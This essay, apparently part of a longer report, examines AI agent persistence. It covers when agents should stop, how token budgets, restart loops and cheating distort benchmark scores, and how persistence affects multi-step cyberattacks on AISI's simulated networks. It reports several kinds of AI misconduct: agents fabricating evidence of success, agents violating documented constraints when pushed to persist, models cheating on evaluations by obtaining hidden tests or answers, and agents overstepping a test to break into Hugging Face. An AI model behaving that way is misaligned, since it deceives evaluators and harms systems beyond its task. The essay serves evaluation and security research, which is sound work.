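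Their example of over-persistence is the Vim task, which the 8K version solved in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13 steps per run, while the 16K version solved it in 3 of 8, averaging 23. In failed runs of the web scraping task, the 16K version often wrote a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem, and then introduced an error while trying to fix it.

The samples are too small to show that longer training caused the decline. If two models each succeeded half the time, their scores over eight attempts would differ by two or more about 45% of the time. Dang and colleagues also treat differences of that size on a single task as noise. Some results in the table don't fit their account either. The supposedly well-balanced 12K version did worst on the Vim task, and the 4K version's runs on that task were the longest of all, at 28 steps.

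Across all tasks, the 16K version averaged 12.7 steps per successful run, and the 12K version averaged 10.8. Some of that difference may be useful effort, because the 16K version solved a maze that no other version did, which took about 20 steps. The safer conclusion is that training on longer recordings stopped raising the total after 12K, and over-persistence is plausibly part of the reason.

No developer appears to have published a comparable training experiment on a frontier model. In related work, *Termination Lag* (2026) reports that coding agents often have a correct fix well before they stop, and cites work by Kim and colleagues in which later edits destroyed a correct fix. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests 17 frontier models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly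 in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were 21 percentage points less accurate at declining than at acting. The benchmark measures whether agents decline tasks they should not carry out, which is related to stopping after repeated failures but not the same.

### Selective persistence

Making models more persistent on every task would help the agents that quit AutoLab's tasks early, but it would also make the broken web scraping scripts more common. A better goal is selective persistence, continuing only when another attempt is worthwhile. To do this, a model has to estimate several things besides its general chance of success.

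A model has to determine whether the work is already good enough and, if it isn't, whether the obstacle is temporary. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) contrasts a command that fails once and works on the next try with a lasting barrier, such as a file system that the agent can't write to. A single error message often isn't enough to show that a barrier is lasting. If a program fails because software is missing, for example, the agent should try to install that software before concluding that it needs outside help.

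The model also has to estimate whether its next attempt differs enough from the failed ones. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding runs, reports that 71% of successful runs included at least one error, so an error alone is no reason to stop. But successful recoveries were much shorter than failed ones. A repair that takes far longer than usual is a sign that the model has misdiagnosed the problem and should reconsider its diagnosis before trying again.

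Another attempt can involve breaking a rule. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report that persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3% on tasks that agents could complete only by violating a documented constraint. An agent that counts only tokens would underestimate the risk of continuing on such tasks.

Stopping at the right time is of little use if the model then misreports the result. In 26% of the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the agent claimed success or results based on fabricated evidence. In an example from *Knowing When to Stop*, an agent that has repaired a program but can't read the test files should keep the repair and report that it couldn't finish checking it.

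An honest report should also distinguish an impossible task from one that no longer seems worth the cost. The agent in the worked example stops while it still estimates a 32% chance that the task is solvable. It should report that six attempts failed and that a different approach might still work, because the user may have more money to spend or have information that the agent lacks.

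## How can an evaluation score hide persistence?

An evaluation score reflects both skill and persistence, so two models can tie in a short test and score very differently in a long one. In tests published in 2026, larger budgets raised average scores by almost 12 percentage points on some benchmarks and by less than one point on others. Scores also depend on how evaluators treat runs in which the model quits or cheats, and on whether the harness makes the model continue.

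### A simple model of success and quitting

The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Each attempt at a task succeeds with chance s. After a failure the agent quits with chance q, and the evaluator allows at most B attempts. The agent reaches a second attempt only if the first one fails and it doesn't quit, which happens with probability r = (1 − s)(1 − q). It reaches a third attempt with probability r², and so on. Its chance of solving the task is therefore

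P(success) = s(1 + r + r² + … + r^(B−1)) = s(1 − r^B) / (1 − r).

As the budget B grows, r^B shrinks towards zero and the score approaches a ceiling of s / (1 − r). This ceiling is 100% for an agent that never quits, but only about 50% if q equals s.

We can compare a skilled agent that quits easily (s = 0.03, q = 0.10) with a less skilled agent that persists (s = 0.02, q = 0.005).

| Attempts allowed | Skilled agent that quits easily | Less skilled agent that persists |
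|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 5 | 12% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 22% | 32% |
| 50 | 24% | 58% |
| 200 | 24% | 80% |

An evaluator who allows five attempts would rank the skilled agent first. At ten attempts the two agents tie, so an evaluator who stopped there could not tell from the scores that the persistent agent would solve more than three times as many tasks as the skilled one at 200 attempts.

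The way runs end gives some evidence of persistence. With ten attempts allowed, the skilled agent quits 54% of its runs, and the limit cuts off another 29%. The persistent agent quits 4% of its runs, and the limit cuts off 78%. An evaluator who counts attempts can also estimate s by dividing successes by attempts, and q by dividing quits by the failures after which the agent could have continued.

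Like the $20 repair example, the formula treats attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed. Quitting reduces the chance of success by more than the formula implies if the agent learns from its failures, and extra attempts help less if the agent keeps repeating one idea. The formula also holds q constant, whereas a sensible agent would vary it.

The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard, and the problem is more serious when they aren't. Suppose an agent never quits, has a 12.7% chance of success per attempt on 23.6% of the tasks, and cannot solve the rest. Its scores match those of the skilled agent in the table at every budget. A flat curve can therefore mean that an agent gave up, or that it kept trying on tasks it could never solve. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to look at how the runs ended.

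### What larger budgets did to scores

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that a score at one budget is enough when the curve of score against budget flattens early. If the curve is still rising, the score partly reflects the budget at which the evaluator stopped.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) presents budget curves for up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the five main benchmarks and reused AISI's earlier results for the other two, which are sets of cyber tasks. The table shows how much the average score on the five main benchmarks rose when the budget was raised well above the usual level.

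| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
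| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely, with a reported spread almost as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

The small gains on the software benchmarks depend on the starting token budget. Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task, from ten minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million tokens in the table correspond to the longest of these limits, which most tasks don't have. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The two results can both be right, because an evaluation that starts at 7.3 million tokens already includes much of the gain from raising a 1 million token budget.

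On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools and, in half of the runs, no information about how good their answers were. But scores kept rising on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models also had no tools, so a lack of tools can't be the whole explanation.

McFadyen and colleagues also used context compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. The harness triggered it whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction or something similar, a model fills its context window before it can use a budget of millions of tokens in one run. Every run in the main experiment used compaction, so the study gives no separate figure for its effect.

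The harness let each model submit up to 999 answers per run and, after each one, prompted it to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. With repeated submissions, the best total score exceeded the first submission's score by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

In half of the runs, the harness gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is realistic for software, where a user can run the tests, but much less so for an open question in history or medicine.

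The gains without feedback probably overstate the gains in ordinary use, because a run counted as solved if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse, a form of over-persistence that the main score hides.

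### Late successes on cyber tasks

The case for larger budgets is strongest for cyber tasks. In March 2026 AISI published a joint study with Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models. Each organisation used some of its private tasks to test models released in November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both older and newer models improved with larger token budgets, and that the newer ones improved more. Older models tended to level off quickly because they lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes, while newer ones could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded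 them as beyond the models' abilities.

The success rates AISI measured rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain of the same size took more tokens than the last. If raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds a certain number of points, adding the same number again means raising it to 250 million.

The illustrative formula doesn't produce that pattern because it treats all tasks as equally hard. The pattern probably arises because tasks vary in difficulty. In later work, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens, so each increase in the token budget allowed agents to complete another group of tasks.

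The joint study had too few runs to estimate any model's success rate precisely, and AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness. But the models ran in the same type of harness, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that the models themselves differ in how well they use a large budget. The difference could come from skill, persistence or both, because a newer model may be more likely to take a hundredth step and also more likely to succeed at it.

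McFadyen and colleagues face the same difficulty. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. But the harness prompted every model to continue after every answer, so greater willingness to continue is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The researchers attribute the progress between generations mainly to newer models solving more tasks, and more consistently.

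### Quits recorded as inability

Most benchmarks score an unsolved task as zero, whether the agent spent its whole budget or stopped after five minutes. AISI has warned that a pass rate alone does not show whether better tools or prompts would let a model solve more tasks. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts of runs and found that refusals and faulty tool use also caused failures. A refusal or an early quit shows little about whether the model could have done the task.

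McFadyen and colleagues' experiment shows how much of a large budget can go unused. Their models had no way to stop, because the harness replied to every unsuccessful or unmarked answer with a request to continue. The closest a model could come to quitting was to repeat itself, since the harness ended the run if a small judge model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

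Most failed runs ended in repetition, even when the harness had told the model that each answer was wrong. Among runs with feedback that never reached a correct answer, repetition ended 99% on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on Terminal-Bench. The rest used up their tokens. On the first three benchmarks, then, the models usually stopped producing new answers long before they reached their token limit.

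Repeating an answer is an imperfect sign of quitting, because a model may repeat an answer when it is confident in it, and the judge may wrongly mark two different answers as the same. Still, the figures are a reason to distrust the phrase "with a budget of 10 million tokens" when a developer doesn't report how many tokens the model used.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends that evaluators state how much they spent on a task before declaring it unsolved, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. The amount reported should be the actual cost of the runs rather than the spending limit, which they may not have reached.

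### Restarts and separate attempts

A harness can also raise a score by removing the agent's option to quit, which sets q to zero in the illustration. The skilled agent's score then rises from 24% to almost 100% at 200 attempts, and from 18% to 26% at ten attempts, with no change in its skill. A reader could easily mistake the gain at ten attempts for a better model.

Lee and colleagues' harness, which sent agents back to work up to six times, shows that this is easy to do. A score from such a harness measures what the model can do when something else makes it persist. That may be what a user with a similar harness wants to know, but the score is a poor guide to how the model behaves when left alone. Comparing it with the score of another developer's model is unfair if that model had to decide for itself when to stop.

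Evaluators can also divide a fixed token budget among several short runs instead of using it all on one long run. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalysing their recorded runs to compare one run at the full token limit with ten runs at a tenth of it. They counted a task as solved by the short runs if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
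| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a run counted as a success if its best answer scored above the median.

Ten short runs did better on average than one long run on every benchmark, but only when each short run was long enough to make progress. Splitting the budget helped on Humanity's Last Exam once the total passed about 219,000 tokens, while Terminal-Bench required at least 5 million. The benefit was smaller for newer models, and three of them (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6) did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The FrontierMath results agree with EdgeBench, where Opus 4.8 scored higher in one continuous run than in six fresh starts.

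A high score from many short runs is therefore weak evidence of persistence. It shows that an agent sometimes succeeds quickly, but someone still has to pick out the correct answer from the ten runs. A model that does best in one long run could get a mediocre score on the same test.

Even a budget curve from long runs can mislead. Evaluators usually run an agent once at a high limit, note when it succeeds, and use that to estimate its score at lower limits. METR points out that this matches separate runs at each limit only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. The small models that Zhang and colleagues tested clearly didn't meet that condition, because they tended to wait until the last action in the stated budget to answer. A curve drawn from their sixteen-action runs would have shown almost no successes by the eighth action, although the models did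 answer by then when the stated budget was eight.

### Cheating counted as success

An agent can also get a passing grade without doing the task. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

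The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research work, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

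Counting a run in which the model cheated as a success credits the model with abilities it may not have. Counting it as a failure means assuming that the model would not have solved the task honestly, when nobody observed whether it would. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for measuring a long time horizon.

Cheating also makes persistence harder to measure. A model that cheats on its fourth attempt has stopped looking for a permitted solution, so its run doesn't show how long it would have kept looking. If a model cheats late in a run and the evaluator doesn't notice, the budget curve rises just as it would after an honest late success. Evaluators therefore need to check late successes for cheating before they credit them to sustained effort.

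Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also try to cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. The rates in its cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating at those rates could easily hide the gain of a point or two that a larger budget brings on some benchmarks.

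### What AISI's token limit does to its time horizons

AISI limits each attempt at a cyber task to 2.5 million tokens. At that limit, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what frontier models can do. AISI keeps the limit so that results stay comparable over time, and because without it the newest models solve almost everything, which makes the horizon impossible to calculate.

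The token limit affects the longest tasks most, because they need the most tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. It did worse on the sixth, but solved it every time when AISI removed the limit. It had failed under the limit because it ran out of tokens, so those failures don't show whether it would have given up.

AISI later recalculated the horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. Someone who reads "2 hours" as the limit of a model's ability would therefore underestimate it by a factor of about seven, at least on tasks like these.

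The 14-hour estimate is rough. In May the longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends beyond the tasks AISI could test. AISI also used a statistical method that limits extreme estimates when a model succeeds almost every time. Such a method can produce an estimate where an ordinary fit would fail, but the estimate then depends partly on the method.

The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend at 50 million tokens is about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. As a rough guide, a trend 60% steeper than one that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months.

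A fixed token limit is still a sensible way to compare models under the same conditions. It measures what a model can do with 2.5 million tokens, and a gain on that measure is a real improvement. But a model that would have quit at 3 million tokens can get the same horizon as one that would have worked productively to 50 million.

### Safety thresholds and the cost of testing

Developers and governments use scores like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves half of a set of dangerous tasks. At ten attempts, both agents in the illustration score 18%. The persistent agent passes the threshold at 39 attempts. The skilled agent never passes it unaided, but it does so at 23 attempts in a harness that restarts it whenever it quits. Its tendency to quit keeps its score low but doesn't offer much protection,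 because a user can write a loop that restarts it.

AISI gives a similar hypothetical example, in which a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A low score supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the score has stopped rising with larger token budgets and most failed runs ended for reasons other than the model quitting. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the limit until more tokens no longer help the model complete harder tasks. Publishing the budget would be a start, since McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources reporting scores on the benchmarks they studied stated no token limit.

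The low end of the curve remains useful. McFadyen and colleagues point out that it indicates what people with few resources could do, while the high end indicates what well-funded groups could do. A threshold based only on the largest affordable budget would not distinguish an ability that costs a few dollars to use from one that costs a fortune.

Long tests are expensive mainly because evaluators need so many of them. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A hundred tasks with ten runs each would therefore cost about $10,000 per model, and comparing prompts or harnesses would add to that.

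Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost first falls as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. It later rises, because most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. Setting the budget at the lowest point is efficient but risky for a safety test. A few hard tasks that a model solves only late in a run may add more to the cost than to the number of successes, and they may be the tasks that matter most.

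Evaluators can save money more safely by cutting unnecessary repeats. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation whether to run a task again. It keeps an estimate of the model's performance on each task and each group of tasks, with a range of uncertainty, and skips the remaining repeats once that range is narrow enough or stops changing. It never ends a run while the agent is still working.

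Toby Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (unrelated to the study of coding agents with the same title) describes tests of the tool, optstop, on 200 tasks with ten planned repeats of each. Across nine settings, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs without changing the overall conclusions, so an evaluator would carry out 60 to 860 runs instead of 2,000.

The savings would probably be smaller for long agent tests. AISI used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose mathematics and science questions take far less time than a cyber task. It notes that an evaluation with fewer planned repeats has fewer to remove. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts can also look like one that never succeeds, so optstop requires more data before stopping when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. Evaluators can also try optstop in a "shadow mode", which completes every planned run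 and reports which ones it would have skipped.

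## How does persistence change what an attacker could do with a model?

Persistence helps an attacker most in long attacks, where every step has to succeed and giving up on one means the whole attack fails. In AISI's tests, recent models have worked for many hours through simulated company networks and taken control of them. Those results reflect growing skill as well as persistence, and nobody has separated the effects of the two. An attacker can also make up for a model's lack of persistence with a simple loop that keeps it running, though this costs money.

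### The arithmetic of a long attack

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as one of AISI's simulated attacks does, and each attempt at a step succeeds with chance s. If the model makes up to k attempts at each step, its chance of completing the attack is

P(completion) = (1 − (1 − s)^k)^32.

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the k attempts at a step succeeds. The model must succeed at all 32 steps.

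| Attempts allowed per step | s = 50% | s = 80% | s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.08% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 77% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 36% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 97% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Without retries, even a model that succeeds at 95% of its attempts completes the 32-step attack less than one time in five. A model that succeeds at 80% completes about one attack in 1,260 without retries, but 77% of attacks if it can try each step up to three times. If it repeats each step until it succeeds, it needs an average of 40 attempts for the whole attack (32 / 0.8), eight more than a run with no failures.

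Quitting has the opposite effect. Suppose the model has no budget limit but abandons the attack with probability q after each failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the model gets past each step with probability s / (s + q(1 − s)). When s is 50%, that is 99% for a model that quits after 1% of its failures and 95% for one that quits after 5%. The two would look almost the same in a short test, but over 32 steps the first completes 73% of its attacks and the second completes 21%.

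The calculation treats every step as equally hard and every failure as harmless. In a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. If a defender notices 5% of failures and shuts the attacker out each time, a model that never quits also completes only 21% of its attacks. Retries also don't help if the model has no chance of completing one of the steps.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

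AISI tests long attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine many separate steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a small corporate network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

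AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 runs. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times AISI's limit for the short cyber tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, so the seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

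AISI then tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first report, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's later figures show 3 of 10.

The rise from 3 to 6 completions in ten runs is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two sets of ten runs with the same underlying completion rate would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely. That improvement could have been small at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard, the completion rate would rise from 30% to 60% if the chance of getting past each step, retries included, rose from 96.3% to 98.4%.

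Average progress on The Last Ones was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it to keep rising beyond that. Some runs must therefore have made progress very late, which a model that quits easily could not do. Recent models gained the most from larger token limits, in line with AISI's joint study with Irregular. But the ranges can't isolate persistence. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that a model may fail on a range because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't sustain a plan over a long attack.

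The same article suggests that long attacks may require more than short tasks do. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by about four months on the short tasks and about seven on the ranges. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence because they cover fewer scenarios.

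The ranges also lack much of a real network's protection. They have no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. As in the table above, a failed attempt uses up only tokens and time. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone has already given it access.

### A harder network

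AISI has since built a more difficult range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. AISI published the results in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the protected part of the network in every run that finished. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 finished runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although in July it had achieved the best result on The Last Ones and nearly completed it.

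GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Working on one attack for almost two days requires sustained effort, but the newer model did the same job in about a third of the time, which suggests that it made better attempts. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on any of its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol may have lacked these skills, the persistence to apply them, or both.

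Several features of the test favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and nobody was responding to alarms, although automated protection was running on the machines. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better harnesses or larger budgets could improve the results. Both warnings are reasonable, because a model can be more capable than this test showed and still fail against a team that notices the attack.

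### When skill replaces effort

ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, tests the narrower ability to turn a known software flaw into a working exploit, one that runs code the attacker has no permission to run. Each task gives the agent a real flaw and an input that triggers it. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 the core of the Linux operating system. An agent succeeds if it retrieves a secret value that it can reach only by running unauthorized code, and if a judge confirms that it used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

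*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent one two-hour attempt per task, with safety filters and the software's standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15.

Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks and worked for an average of 14 minutes per task, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15 and averaged 67 minutes. Wang and colleagues read the trajectories and found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had judged the flaw impossible to exploit. It may well have missed some successes by stopping early, but extra time did little for Opus 4.6 in a separate test with six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within the first half-hour and then made virtually no progress, whereas Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the two-hour mark.

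Opus 4.7 must sometimes have been right to stop. The blog post *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an estimate by *ExploitGym*'s creators that only 60% to 70% of the tasks in the benchmark's standard setting have a solution. On the rest, a persistent model wastes budget that it would save by stopping early.

Later models have scored much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which used substantially fewer output tokens. If the estimate of solvable tasks is right, Astra solved roughly 61% to 71% of them. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, later scored 48.5%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures. They aren't directly comparable with the two-hour results, because the company tested Astra and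 Sol without a time limit.

OpenAI also built a test from 20 recent browser flaws, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%. On this small set, looser limits roughly doubled Sol's score but left it below a third of Astra's.

Greater skill can therefore replace effort, as the chain calculation shows. A model that succeeds at 50% of its attempts and has a 5% chance of quitting after each failure completes 21% of 32-step attacks. Raising its success rate to 80% lets it complete 67%, almost as many as cutting its chance of quitting to 1% would. The more skilled model also fails less often, so the attack takes fewer attempts. So a short run is not evidence that a model is safe, and a monitor that flags only unusually long sessions would miss an attacker whose model succeeds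 in few attempts.

### Can an attacker supply the persistence?

The main objection to worrying about a model's persistence is that an attacker can add it from outside, so the model's own tendency to persist should make little difference to what the attacker can do. A few lines of code can restart a model whenever it stops, as Lee and colleagues' harness did.

How well the loop works depends on what survives a restart. The next table again uses a 32-step attack and a model that succeeds in half its attempts. It assumes that each time the model quits, the loop sends it back to the first step.

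| Chance of quitting after a failure | Single runs that complete the attack | Average attempts needed with the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 64 |
| 1% | 73% | 75 |
| 5% | 21% | 151 |
| 10% | 5% | 402 |

The loop always succeeds eventually, but it needs about six times as many attempts if the model quits after 10% of its failures. If the loop could return the model to the point where it quit, with nothing forgotten, the average would be 64 attempts in every row.

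Real loops fall somewhere between these two cases. Among other things, they lose context. A restarted model may still have its files and network access, but it may not know which approaches failed or why. On EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 did worse when it had to start afresh. OpenAI points out that even the summaries that let a long run continue can drop the reason a fix failed. The company's coding tool can now keep notes across context windows and search earlier ones. An attacker whose harness did the same would lose less with each restart.

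A restart also gives the model no guidance on what to try next. If Opus 4.7 has judged a flaw impossible to exploit, it may well do so again in a new run. Prompting it for a new approach may not help either, since most failed runs in McFadyen and colleagues' tests ended in repetition despite such prompts. Fresh starts can help a model abandon a bad idea, but only if each run is long enough to make progress. That is a serious restriction in an attack that takes a human expert 20 hours.

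An attacker with an ordinary account pays for every restart. Zero Energy's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra is $168, so a sixfold increase would bring it to about $1,000, which might deter someone who is merely curious but hardly a criminal group. An attacker with a stolen account leaves the bill to its owner. One who runs an open-weight model pays only for computing, and no provider can cut off the session. Providers of closed models can do so. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of runs, and the model made no progress towards an exploit in the others.

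Much of the objection still holds, because a capable attacker with money and a good harness can get most of the benefit of persistence from a model that tends to quit. A safety assessment therefore shouldn't count quitting as protection. The model's own tendency matters more to attackers who lack the skill to build such a harness, because a persistent model saves them the work. It also matters when there is no attacker, because a persistent model can keep going past the limits of its task without anyone writing a loop, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

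### What defenders can rely on

After that incident, OpenAI described its models as "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if they lack sufficient safeguards. It expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. The NCSC estimates that open models with Astra's cyber abilities will probably appear during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

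Defenders should therefore stop relying on security measures that work mainly by making an attack tedious. A person may give up after the twentieth failure and move on to an easier target, but a persistent model can make a hundred attempts overnight for a few dollars. Obscure systems and small targets also lose some of their protection, because an attacker who wouldn't spend a week of an expert's time on them may be willing to spend $168.

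Measures that block an attack altogether lose less of their effectiveness. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful *ExploitGym* tasks with standard defences switched on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21 and Opus 4.6's from 15 to zero. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but the strongest models still succeeded often enough that no single barrier is sufficient.

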